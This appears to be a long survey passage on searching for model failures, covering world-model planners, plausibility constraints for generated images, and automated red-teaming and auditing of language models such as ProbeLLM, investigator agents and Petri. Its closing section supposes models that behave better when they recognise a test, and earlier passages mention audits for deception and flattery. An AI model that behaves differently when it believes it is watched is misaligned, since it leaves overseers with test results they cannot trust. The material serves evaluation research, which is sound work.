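Shi and colleagues studied prediction errors because such errors could mislead a planner. They tested this in their appendix by comparing two planners that chose from the same kinds of proposed action sequences. One ranked the proposals by the world model's predictions, and the other by running them in the real simulator. The difference in results shows how much worse planning is when it relies on the world model. The table shows the share of the block's distance to the goal that each planner removed, with a negative number if the block ended up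 further away.

| Starting positions | Planner using the world model | Planner using the simulator | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk in retests | −10.0% | 34.4% | 44 points |
| Middling scores | 6.1% | 53.2% | 47 points |
| Chosen at random | 4.5% | 37.3% | 33 points |

Relying on the world model harmed planning about as much at the middling positions as at the riskiest ones. With four positions per group and eight seeds for each, the test could have missed a moderate difference. But it gives no good evidence that the failures BasinLens found are especially harmful to planning. The world model ranked plans poorly in all three groups.

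A likely reason is that much of the prediction error is the same for every plan, like the extra 50 cm in the block example. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) separates the average error into a part that all candidate actions share and a part that differs between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 model-task combinations. A search for high prediction error can therefore return many inputs where the planner still chooses correctly. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) also finds that improvements in planning follow a decision-based measure more closely than they follow prediction error.

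A tester who cares about planning could search directly for starting positions where the model ranks plans wrongly. Each query would take more work, because the tester would have to carry out several plans from the same position to learn their true order. The tester would probably also have to search beyond the usual test problems. When Tian and colleagues ran LeWorldModel on ordinary PushT problems, the final plan failed on only 8% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

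### What the search leaves open

BasinLens counts all 12,016 starting positions equally, so it can't estimate how often the failures would occur in use. It also can't show that a tester has found every failure region. In 29 of the 64 runs, BasinLens used all its queries without reaching a score of 1.60, although the other runs found inputs that scored that high. A tester who did only one of those 29 runs might conclude that the model had no failures of that size. The search also excluded inputs between the grid points.

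The search also doesn't measure how much training data lies near each input. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* proposes that world models go wrong mainly where they had little training data, which would help explain why failures cluster. Testing that explanation on PushT would require comparing the risky starting positions with the training recordings.

The list of allowed values is easy to check, but someone has to write it. *PROWL* (2026) instead trains a policy to take actions that expose large errors in a world model of the game Minecraft, while penalising it for straying too far from normal behaviour. It then trains the world model on those errors. When the penalty was weak, the policy exploited the reward instead of finding useful failures. The penalty keeps behaviour close to normal on average, but unlike a list of allowed values, it does not rule out any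 particular input.

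## Generated inputs: how plausibility is defined and checked

Shi and colleagues could check every starting position against a list of allowed values, but photographs have no such list. A colour picture of 225 by 225 pixels consists of about 152,000 numbers, and nearly every combination of values gives meaningless static. A search that can set these numbers freely will find errors at once, but mostly on pictures that no camera would take. The tester therefore has to specify which pictures could really occur, and different ways of doing this lead to different failures.

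### Six constraints and their usual errors

| Constraint | How it works | What it wrongly lets through | What it wrongly rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rules on fields | Each setting has a list or range of allowed values | Impossible combinations of allowed values | Anything the fields don't describe |
| Bound on distance | The search may change a real input only slightly | Noise that no camera would add | Real inputs unlike those in the data |
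| Density penalty | The score falls as an input becomes less typical of the data | Very untypical inputs with a very high error | Rare but real inputs |
| Latent space | The search varies the short code from which a generator draws a picture | Pictures whose correct answer has changed | Whatever the generator can't draw |
| Named edits | The search applies changes such as rain, blur or a new pose | Edits too strong for anyone to recognise the object | Changes that nobody named |
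| Human review | People look at the results and reject some | Pictures that look fine but could not occur | Real but unfamiliar pictures |

Hard rules, such as the typed fields in BasinLens, usually apply to one field at a time, so they can allow a scene in which a school bus collects children during the summer holidays. Excluding that scene requires a rule about the combination of fields, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of fields.

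A bound on distance also fails because the distance between two pictures has little to do with what they show. Take a grey picture of 225 × 225 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255. Dimming every pixel by 10 produces a picture at a distance of 10 × √50,625 = 2,250 from the original. Painting out a stop arm that covers 15 × 15 pixels, by changing each pixel by 100, produces one at a distance of only 100 × √225 = 1,500. A bound of 2,000 would exclude the slightly darker picture but allow the one without the stop arm, even though the car may need to act differently when the arm is missing.

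A *generative model* is a network that learns from real pictures to produce new ones. Many such models produce each picture from a short list of numbers, called its *latent code*. Most codes give a fairly realistic picture, and a search over codes has far fewer numbers to vary than if it changed pixels directly. But small changes to the code can turn one object into another.

### Trading error against density

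A density model gives each input a number that is high if the input is typical of the data and low if it is unusual. The search then looks for the input with the highest value of

score = loss + w × log density

where the loss measures how wrong the tested model is and the weight w sets how much plausibility counts. (Adaptive stress testing makes a similar trade with the likelihood of disturbances.) Here are three invented pictures:

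| Picture | Loss | Log density | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −12 | **5** | 1.4 | −7 |
| B | 3 | −4 | 3 | **1.8** | −1 |
| C | 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | **0.5** |

With w = 0, density doesn't matter and the search picks A. With w = 0.3 it picks B, and with w = 1 it picks C. The choice changes at w = 0.25, where A and B tie, and at w = 0.5, where B and C tie.

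A is the worst error, but its density is about 3,000 (e⁸) times lower than B's, so it may well be nonsense. C has the opposite problem, because it may not be an error at all. If the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer, that probability is 0.7% for A, 5% for B and 22% for C. With ten classes, 22% can be the highest probability, in which case the model is right about C. A tester who sets the weight too high can get a list of ordinary pictures that the model handles correctly.

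The formula doesn't determine the right weight. A weight that works for small pictures may be too large for big ones, because the log density adds up contributions from every pixel. The tester could instead set a floor, for example by rejecting any input with a log density below −5, and then take the highest loss among the rest, which here gives B. A large error then can't make up for a log density below the floor, though the tester still has to choose where to set it.

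### Why a learned density can hide the failure

A deeper problem with both versions is that the density model may not distinguish impossible scenes from real ones missing from its training data. If the tester trains it on the car's own training recordings, and those all come from July, when schools are closed, it gives a low density to a scene with a child boarding a school bus, perhaps as low as to one with a bus hovering above the road. If the densities are equal and the car fails equally badly in both scenes, they get the same score whatever the penalty's weight, and a strong penalty excludes both.

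A density learned from the model's own data assigns low plausibility to unobserved inputs because they are unobserved, and loosening the plausibility threshold enough to admit them also admits nonsense. The only real solution is to use knowledge from outside that data. For example, a traffic engineer knows that school buses stop for children even if no recording shows it, and a generator trained on a much larger collection of images may be able to produce such a scene.

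### Human judgements and automatic validators

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured errors of both kinds. They ran five tools that generate failing inputs for image classifiers on handwritten digits and on photographs of house numbers and everyday objects. For each task they chose one correct label, either the digit 5 or pizza, and collected images that the classifier labelled as something else. They took 100 images per tool for each of the two digit tasks and 20 per tool for the everyday objects.

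Riccio and Tonella then recruited 220 people online. Two people looked at each image and chose what it showed, with an option for "none of these". An image counted as valid if both people recognised something from the task, and as invalid if neither did. Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the two people disagreed.

Two automatic validators judged the same images. Both use a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. The network learns from the classifier's training images, so it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The validator rejects an image if the rebuilding error is above a set limit. SelfOracle sets this limit so that it would reject only 0.01% of normal images. DAIV chooses the limit that best separates the training images from a foreign set, such as pictures of clothes for the digit task.

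On average, the validators agreed with people on 78% of images, which Riccio and Tonella call a good consensus. That seems too generous, because people accepted so many of the images that a validator that accepted everything would have agreed with them on about 88%, using the same averaging. People rejected 95 images. SelfOracle rejected 29 of these, all from one batch of 76 images in which it rejected 75. DAIV rejected 40 of the 95, including 30 from the same batch, where it rejected every image.

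That batch came from DeepJanus, a tool that redraws a digit as an outline and moves the outline's control points. Its house numbers are black and white shapes, whereas the autoencoders had trained on photographs. People recognised 46 of the 76 as house numbers, and both validators rejected all 46. This error is to be expected from a density learned on the model's own data.

On everyday objects, the validators made the opposite error. Both accepted all 80 generated images, because the autoencoders had trained on such varied photographs that they could rebuild almost anything. Of the 20 images made by a tool called Sinvad, the two people agreed on only ten, and they rejected four of those ten.

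Sometimes a validator accepted invalid images and rejected valid ones from the same set. DeepXplore, a tool that changes the lighting and adds patches to an image, often lightened the black background of the handwritten digits. The validator SelfOracle accepted all 18 of the DeepXplore images that people rejected, but only 15 of the 75 that people recognised.

Human review has limits too. The two people agreed on at least 93% of the handwritten digits from each tool, but on only 68% to 76% of the house numbers. They also judged whether they could recognise an image, which is a weaker test than whether it could occur. People accepted 96% to 100% of the images from DLFuzz, which adds noise to the pixels, but Riccio and Tonella note that such noise would be hard to find in the real world unless the camera was faulty. So the share of plausible images is probably lower than the share people called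 valid.

### Tests that change the right answer

A valid image is useful as a test only if the tester knows the right answer. The tools work on the assumption that their changes don't alter that answer, for example, that an altered 5 is still a 5. In the table, "Label kept" is the share of valid images that people still put in the original class.

| Tool | What it changes | Digits: valid | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept | Objects: valid | Objects: label kept |
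|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | Latent code | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Inner layers of a generator | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | Outline of the digit | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

Validity alone overstates Sinvad's success on house numbers. People recognised 90% of its images, but only 9% of those were still 5s, so about 8% (90% × 9%) of the images on which people agreed were real errors by the classifier. On the rest, the classifier may have been right not to label the image a 5.

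A low rate of changed labels is enough to cause this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator makes 1,000 variants of a 5 and accidentally turns 100 of them into other digits. The classifier labels all 100 correctly and gets 1% of the remaining 900 wrong. The tool reports 109 failures, of which only nine are real. The better the classifier, the larger the share of false failures, because a search for inputs it doesn't classify as 5s will mostly find inputs that aren't 5s.

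The photographs, rather than the tools, may account for some of the lost labels, because the house numbers are only 32 pixels wide and people may misread some of the unaltered ones too. The study also used only one class per task, so the rates could be quite different for a 1 or an 8. Even so, the average for house numbers was only 38%, so a tester should have people label the reported failures before counting them, which takes much less work than labelling every test.

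### Moves in embedding space

A search can also move a point directly through the tested model's embedding space, without generating an image. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) studied when such moves change a prediction. They put a linear classifier on top of networks that turn an image or text into an embedding z, then moved z step by step towards the runner-up class. The search stayed within a fixed distance of the starting point and stopped when the prediction changed or the steps ran out.

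They related the outcome to two distances. The first is the distance to the decision boundary, approximately

d = |g| / ‖∇g‖

where g is the gap between the classifier's scores for its top two classes and ‖∇g‖ is the fastest rate at which that gap can change. If the gap is 3 and a step of length 1 can change it by at most 2, the boundary is 1.5 away. The second is *local support*, which they measure by the distance from z to the 20th nearest example of the runner-up class. A prediction can change as soon as z crosses the boundary, even in a place far from any real example. Gemou and colleagues call this an unsupported flip.

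The two distances together predicted success better than distance to the boundary alone, and overall accuracy predicted it poorly. Two models that classify digits differed by one percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in how often the search could change their predictions. For one model that combined film posters with plot summaries, retraining only the final classifier changed the success rate by up to 59 points and accuracy by 2. The number of nearby prediction changes is therefore a poor guide to how often a model errs.

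An invented embedding can have good local support even if no input produces it. Suppose that each input is a single number x and the network turns it into the embedding (x, x²). The inputs 0 and 2 have embeddings (0, 0) and (2, 4), and the point halfway between them is (1, 2). No input has this embedding, because the only input that could give a first coordinate of 1 is 1 itself, and its embedding is (1, 1). If the data include the input 1, the invented embedding is only 1 unit from that of a real example, so a rule that allows distances up to 1.2 would accept it.

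Embeddings of photographs have hundreds of dimensions, so a search has many more ways to reach points that no real picture would produce. Gemou and colleagues acknowledge that a successful change in embedding space doesn't guarantee a plausible input. In one of their examples, a search moves the embedding of an 8 until the classifier labels it a 3. To indicate where the search ended, they show the nearest training image of a 3, which is a real 3 rather than an altered 8. To use the result as a test, somebody would have to find or draw a picture with the new embedding and then check what it shows.

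### Rendered scenes and named edits

Searching over named settings avoids this problem, because a program can produce a picture for every combination. In *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, Shu, Liu and colleagues (2020) did this with three-dimensional models of objects such as lamps and caps. They varied nine settings, including the strength and position of the light and the position of the camera, each within a fixed range. They looked for combinations that lowered the probability a classifier gave to the right class.

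They compared two kinds of search. One used a Gaussian process with an upper confidence bound, and the other used reinforcement learning, in which a network proposes settings and learns to repeat the kinds that most lowered the probability of the right class. They tested one object from each of 55 classes, choosing the one the classifier recognised best. The table shows the average probability of the right class.

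| Classifier | Search | Start | 100 iterations | 300 iterations | 500 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Gaussian process | 60% | 44% | 30% | 25% |
| AlexNet | Reinforcement learning | 64% | 66% | 19% | 2% |
| ResNet34 | Gaussian process | 64% | 55% | 48% | 46% |
| ResNet34 | Reinforcement learning | 69% | 69% | 39% | 13% |

The Gaussian process was ahead after 100 iterations and reinforcement learning was far ahead after 500. The comparison may favour reinforcement learning, since it learned from batches of 32 and may have used many more pictures per iteration.

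Plausibility here depends entirely on the ranges allowed for each setting. Shu and colleagues wanted people to be able to recognise the object at every allowed setting. But the camera could be at any height, including directly below the object, and the light could be weak and on the far side of the object. People may be able to recognise the object under each of these settings alone, but the combination may leave a dark shape that nobody could name. Some of the drop from 64% to 2% could come from such pictures.

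*Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024) also used reinforcement learning, but to edit existing photographs. Its search chose among 125 combinations of rotation, darkening and colour saturation. Each time the classifier gave a wrong answer, the search received a reward roughly proportional to ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the classifier's highest probability. A mistake made with 99% confidence earned about twice as much as one made with 90% confidence. There are few enough combinations that a tester could also try them all on a sample of photographs, which would show how much testing the search saves.

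In Sagar and colleagues' method, a user reviews a summary of the failures after the search and marks the ones that matter. In their example, a car fails equally in snow and in rain but will drive only in a tropical city, so the user can set the snow failures aside. The review takes only one to four pieces of feedback. It covers how likely the conditions are in use but doesn't check whether each edited picture is recognisable.

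### Combining edits

Conditions often occur together, and the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the results for large combinations from those for smaller ones. They used three edits, each with a strength from 0 to 5, which gives 216 combinations: one with no edits, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with all three. They ran the 91 combinations with at most two edits and trained a *random forest*, which averages many decision trees, to predict a model's accuracy on the other 125.

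Edits often interact, and the random forest can learn this from the pairs. If the edits acted independently, multiplying the accuracies for single edits would be enough. A model that stays correct on 90% of blurred images, 80% of darkened ones and 70% of enlarged ones would then be correct on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, of images with all three edits.

Arif and colleagues checked the predictions against complete results for four image tasks and one text task. Over 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy, although this includes combinations the forest had trained on. The forest had not trained on any combinations from the hardest region, where all three edits had a strength of 3 or more, and its estimate of the average accuracy there was off by at most 10.9 points. The method needed 58% to 83% fewer runs of the tested model.

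Testing edits in pairs would miss an interaction that appears only when three edits are combined. Arif and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using part of the budget for three-way tests if a tester suspects one.

They leave it to the user to choose plausible edits, but they tested an automatic measure of picture quality, the *kernel inception distance* (KID). It compares the features of a set of edited pictures with those of the originals, and a higher value means the two sets are less alike. On driving scenes, they judged by eye that values up to about 0.06 were generally acceptable. Two combinations of edits with the same total strength had values of about 0.04 and 0.09, so total strength is a poor guide to plausibility.

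KID also had failures on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Among pictures with the same KID value, people could identify some but not others, and some pictures with a higher value were easier to identify than some with a lower one. One reason is that KID gives one value to a whole set of pictures with the same edits, even if those edits ruin one photograph and leave another clear.

Someone also has to think of the edits. *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) presents DeepTheia, a tool that removes this step. It extracts features from a neural network already trained on the subject, then uses a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to produce images with different values of those features. People in a study found that the images DeepTheia grouped together seemed to belong together. This makes the results easier to interpret, but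 a group can be coherent even if its images no longer match their original labels.

### Searching with text-to-image models

A text-to-image model draws a picture from a written description, so a tester can name conditions that no editing program offers. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, used such a model to look for conditions in which classifiers fail to recognise a minivan. Their descriptions varied the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, giving 18,720 combinations.

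They tested 1,230 of these, or about 7%, with 16 pictures for each. They chose the 1,230 so that every combination of values for any three of the parts appeared at least once. If a failure depends on the van being orange, seen from behind and in snow, at least one tested description contains all three. The tests could still miss a failure that needs four particular values.

One of the descriptions that caused the most errors was a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. The classifier VGG16 labelled 25% of these pictures as snowplows, and ViT-B/16 did so for 300 of 1,000. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are orange or in snow more often than minivans, and that a plow would not be visible from behind. Changing only one part of a neutral description did not mislead ViT-B/16. At least three parts were needed to explain most of the variation in the snowplow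 predictions, so a method that learns only from pairs, like the one in TestifAI, would probably underestimate this failure.

The text-to-image model partly avoids the dilemma about density because it learned from its own, much broader collection of pictures. It can draw an orange minivan in the snow even if the classifier's training data had none. Naming each kind of object in the description also covers rare kinds better than generating many pictures from a general description. In a test with 100 kinds of car, Metzen and colleagues generated 40,000 pictures from the description "An image of a car", and at least one kind made up less than 0.01% of them. When they named each kind in turn, every kind made up at least 0.5%, close to the 1% expected from an even spread.

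### When the generator makes the mistake

A generator can draw the wrong thing. If it draws a snowplow when the description asks for a minivan, a classifier that answers "snowplow" is right, but the search records an error. Let g be the share of pictures in which the generator draws the wrong object, and e the classifier's error rate on the rest. If the classifier recognises that the wrong objects aren't minivans, the measured error is

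g + (1 − g) × e

Suppose e is 3% for every description. A common scene with g = 2% then has a measured error of about 5%, and a strange scene with g = 30% has a measured error of about 32%. The search will report the strange scene as a failure, although the classifier does equally well on both. Unusual combinations are probably harder to draw, so g is likely to be largest for the rare groups the tester wants to examine.

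Metzen and colleagues reduce the problem by ranking descriptions by the median result of their 16 pictures instead of the mean, so a few bad pictures have little effect. This doesn't help when most of the pictures are bad. Mistakes will often cluster this way, because a generator that can't draw a certain combination will get most of those pictures wrong. If mistakes were independent, a bad majority should be rare, since an automatic check found that about 89% of the pictures matched their description in the test with 100 kinds of car. The median also hides real failures that affect fewer than half of the pictures, such as VGG16's 25%.

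Another check is to compare several classifiers on the same pictures. ConvNeXt-B labelled only 1% of the snowy minivans as snowplows, against 25% for VGG16, which suggests that most of the pictures did show minivans. If all the classifiers fail, the check is inconclusive, because they may share a weakness or the pictures may be wrong.

A better check uses real photographs. Metzen and colleagues searched a large public collection for photographs matching the description, removed unsuitable ones by hand and kept 16. The classifiers labelled between six and eight of them as snowplows, so the failure is not just a product of the generator. But ConvNeXt-B failed on only 1% of the generated pictures, compared with six of the 16 photographs (38%). Even with so few photographs, chance can't explain that gap. The photographs may be unusually hard, or the generator may draw minivans that are easier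 to recognise than real ones. In either case, the error rate on generated pictures can't be taken as an estimate of the error rate on real ones.

Generators can also hide failures. In a second search, Metzen and colleagues looked at generated pictures of people and found demographic groups in which one classifier labelled up to 25% of the pictures as apes. The search would have missed these errors if the generator couldn't draw those groups. Newer generators aren't necessarily better at exposing errors. Metzen and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, and an older version was much better than two later ones at exposing errors they had planted. They think the older version followed descriptions more faithfully.

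## Searches over ordinary prompts to language models

For a language model, the plausible inputs to search are prompts that an ordinary user could send, such as questions and requests. They exclude text that attackers design to get around the model's safeguards.

A search can move a bus from 40 metres away to 41, but it can't change the wording of a prompt by such small numerical steps. How close two prompts are also depends on their meaning. "May I pass a school bus with its stop arm out?" and "May I pass a school bus with its stop arm in?" differ by one word but have different right answers. "Do I have to wait while kids get off the yellow bus?" shares few words with the first question but asks nearly the same thing. Trying every prompt is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words, nearly all of them nonsense. Most searches therefore have another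 language model write the prompts, much as AutoODD used one to propose digits and colours to test.

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. If a prompt gets a bad answer 1% of the time, there is about a 90% chance that ten sampled answers will include no bad ones.

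Testers also have to decide which answers are failures. No formula can determine whether an answer flatters the user, for example, so they usually use another language model, the *judge*. Its mistakes become part of the measured error.

### Searching for questions that a model gets wrong

*ProbeLLM* makes judging easier by using only questions with a checkable answer. Its search has six steps:

1. Ask the tested model questions from an existing benchmark until it has got a set number wrong. These are the starting points.
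2. Choose between a "Macro" search, which looks for new topics, and a "Micro" search, which varies questions already asked.
3. Within that search, choose an earlier question to build on.
4. Have GPT-5.2 write a new question and a reference answer, using web search and Python to check the facts and sums.
5. Put the question to the tested model and have GPT-5.2 compare its answer with the reference.
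6. Update the counts of tests and failures and return to step 2.

For a Macro question, GPT-5.2 receives a typical example of each topic so far and must write about a different one. For a Micro question, it changes a detail of the earlier question, such as a name or a quantity.

Steps 2 and 3 both take the option with the highest value of

failures / tests + β √(ln(total tests) / tests)

where "total tests" counts the tests of all the options together. This is an upper confidence bound with counts in place of a Gaussian process. Suppose Macro has had 10 tests and four failures, and Micro has had 40 tests and 22 failures. With β = 1, Macro scores 1.03 and Micro 0.86, so the search looks for a new topic even though Micro has the higher failure rate. If β is below 0.48, it stays with Micro.

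After the search, a language model describes how each wrong answer differs from the reference answer. The method combines this description and the question into a single embedding, so that failures are grouped by type of error and not only by topic. A clustering algorithm then finds dense groups and sets isolated cases aside. A language model describes each group from a few typical failures and a few at the group's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs should keep the description from being too broad.

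One group came from database design. In the example, the model stored a book's author in both the table of books and a separate table of authors, so a later correction could leave the two in conflict. That design is a failure case, and the model's tendency to add redundant columns across related questions is the failure mode.

### How much the search found

*ProbeLLM* tested 12 models on questions developed from five benchmarks, with 100 tests per benchmark. Each test cost less than $0.10, so a full set of 500 cost less than $50. The models got between 31% and 90% of the questions wrong, depending on the model and the benchmark. The search targets hard questions, so these rates don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. In a separate comparison over four benchmarks, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, got 75% wrong, and its failures fell into 16 groups. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, got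 29% wrong, with failures in five groups.

The team also ran two earlier methods on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. AutoDetect uses the model's wrong answers to identify weak topics, then writes harder questions on them. PAIR rewrites a question in response to the model's last answer. The table shows the share of questions the model got wrong.

| Starting benchmark | AutoDetect | PAIR | *ProbeLLM* |
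|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 45% | 35% | 75% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 46% | 38% | 90% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67% | 46% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 38% | 44% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56% | 40% | 78% |

The lead is large, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the search. The other two methods did not have the web search and Python tools, which the team credits for its better questions. A fairer baseline would use the same question writer and tools but pick topics at random. The error rate rose with the depth of the search on four of the five benchmarks, which is some evidence that searching helps. PAIR is also an odd comparison because it is an attack method, and the team includes it only as a reference point.

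The tested models' error rates depended on which model wrote the questions. GPT-5.2 got 32% of the questions wrong when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 46% when the older Llama 3.3 70B did. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 31% and 56%. Perhaps more of Llama's reference answers were wrong, so that the tested models lost marks for correct answers. That seems likelier than the weaker model writing harder questions.

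Five human reviewers checked a sample of the questions and judged about 94% of the reference answers correct. For a model that gets 80% of its questions wrong, the other 6% hardly matter. But if GPT-5.2 answered the questions with faulty reference answers correctly and was marked wrong, they would account for about a fifth of its 29% error rate.

The failure modes need more checking than the failure cases. A mode contains only failures by definition, so the model's accuracy on it is zero, as with slices built from a model's own errors. The reviewers' ratings of the descriptions are encouraging, at 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness, but people in Johnson's study were no more likely to be right about a slice when it looked coherent. A better test would be to write new questions from the description alone and count how many the model gets wrong. Depending on the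 model, 32% to 51% of the failures belonged to no group.

The paper also offers a proof that Micro search confirms a failure mode. If each variant of a failed question fails with probability at least p, then n variants produce at least one more failure with probability at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is correct, but one more failure is weak evidence of a failure mode when the model fails often. A model that gets 30% of questions wrong on every topic would fail at least one of five variants 83% of the time.

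### Judge errors and rare failures

Suppose a judge catches every failure but also flags 2% of good answers. If 1% of 10,000 answers are failures, the judge reports all 100 of them along with 198 of the 9,900 good answers. About two thirds of its reports are false, and the measured failure rate is 3% instead of 1%. In general, if p is the true failure rate and f is the share of good answers that the judge wrongly flags,

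share of false reports = (1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

| True failure rate | Real failures in 10,000 | False reports | Share of reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 140 | 4% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 95% |

The same judge is therefore good enough for a search like *ProbeLLM*, where failures are common, but nearly useless by itself for a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand answers. In the team's check, reviewers agreed with the judge on every answer in the sample. By the 3/p rule, perfect agreement on 100 good answers would still be consistent with a false-alarm rate of 3%. To keep false reports to a tenth of all reports when the true failure rate is 1%, the judge can flag only about one good answer in 900. To confirm that accuracy, people would have to check about 2,700 good answers and find no false alarms.

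It is much less work for people to read the 298 reports. A second judge could also help. If it made mistakes at the same rate as the first judge and independently of it, only about four of the 198 false reports would remain. But two language models may well misread the same answers, for instance by treating a quoted threat as a real one.

Searching makes the problem worse, because a search that rewards high scores from the judge will move towards prompts that the judge scores wrongly. Retesting with fresh answers doesn't remove this error if the same judge scores them.

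### Searching for a described behaviour

Some testers start from a behaviour and look for prompts that cause it. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained "investigator" models for this. An investigator receives a description of a behaviour and writes prompts likely to produce it. Ideally it would draw them in proportion to

P(prompt) × P(behaviour | prompt)

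The first factor is how likely the prompt is as ordinary text, which keeps prompts plausible, as the density penalty does for pictures. The second is the elicitation probability. The investigator first learns by imitating examples, then from comparisons between more and less successful prompts. A further stage pushes it to find new strategies, since otherwise it could keep repeating one that works. Its prompts led the tested model to make up facts 85% of the time, which again is not the model's error rate in ordinary use.

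This kind of training works poorly when the behaviour is very rare, because almost every prompt earns a reward of zero. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has a method for this case called the *propensity bound*. According to the lab's profile in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the method gives a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a criterion written in plain language. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* explains that sampling the responses from a separate proposal model gives the investigator a smoother reward.

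The mathematics behind such a bound resembles importance sampling. Let p be the tested model's distribution over responses to a prompt, and let q be a proposal that produces only responses with the behaviour. The elicitation probability is at least the average of p/q over responses drawn from q. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

ln(elicitation probability) ≥ average over q of ln(p(response) / q(response))

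Suppose the behaviour can take two wordings, which the model produces with probabilities of one and four in a million, and the proposal picks each half the time. Dividing the model's probabilities by the proposal's gives ratios of two and eight in a million. The average of their logarithms corresponds to a lower bound of four in a million, close to the true total of five. The tester needs only a few responses instead of millions to learn this, but must know the probability that the tested model assigns to each one. Transluce worked with models whose weights are public, which makes these probabilities easy to obtain.

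A prompt found this way could still be an isolated failure. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead searches over categories of prompts, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." One model, trained on real user queries, proposes categories, and another writes varied queries that fit them. The tested model answers these queries, and a scoring model rates how badly each answer breaks a stated principle, for example that the assistant should not be sexist. The category's score is the average of these ratings. A filter measures how openly a query asks for bad behaviour, so that the search favours innocent questions that get bad answers.

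One search algorithm uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories. A second keeps a list of the worst queries so far, has a language model describe what they share, and then tries new queries from related categories and from random ones. In tests on seven models and 12 principles, both algorithms found categories where the models did worse than in those found by random sampling with the same number of queries, and the second algorithm was usually faster. One failure depended on a combination of three attributes. Questions about the future of technology were far more likely to get an answer in which AI rules humanity if they were in Chinese and asked for a list in order.

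Of the searches over prompts, this one comes closest to finding failure regions in the form a tester needs, because anyone can tell whether a query fits the category before seeing the answer. The scores still need to be retested on held-out queries. A trained model assigns them, so a person should also read the answers before anyone relies on the scores.

### Automated audits

An audit tests a model over whole conversations. In October 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Petri, an open-source auditing tool that uses three language models. The *auditor* reads a short instruction describing a situation to explore. It plays the user, writes the tested model's background instructions and makes up the results of any tools that the model calls. The tested model, or *target*, responds, and the third model, the *judge*, scores the conversation for behaviours such as deception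 or flattery. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 of these instructions. Two auditors each ran every instruction once, giving 362 conversations per target, and three judges scored them all. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Anthropic warns that the scores are meaningful mainly as comparisons between models, because they depend on how many of the instructions could provoke a given behaviour.

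The current version, Petri 3.0, separates the auditor from the target so users can change either one. It also brings in Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which examines a few chosen behaviours in more depth while Petri covers many. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in May that an independent non-profit had taken over Petri's development.

Retesting an audit is harder than retesting a single prompt. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that the auditor invents a new user, new data and new surrounding software in every run. If a failure disappears on the second run, the tester can't tell whether the target behaved differently by chance or because the situation changed.

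The methods also differ in how they keep their inputs realistic:

| Method | What it searches over | How it keeps inputs realistic |
|---|---|---|
| *ProbeLLM* | Questions with checkable answers | No check on whether anyone would ask them |
| Investigators (Li and colleagues) | Prompts for a described behaviour | Favours prompts that are likely as text |
| Investigators (Transluce) | Prompts for a described behaviour | Trains them to write realistic prompts |
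| Rahn and colleagues | Categories of user query | Models trained on real queries, plus a filter for openly bad requests |
| Petri | Conversations that grow from written instructions | A classifier asks for rewrites of implausible turns |

### Models that recognise a test

An unrealistic prompt can hide a failure, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 5% of the conversations it treats as real and in 0.5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, an audit measures 1.4% misbehaviour. If more realistic prompts reduce recognition to 40%, the audit measures 3.2%, although the model hasn't changed.

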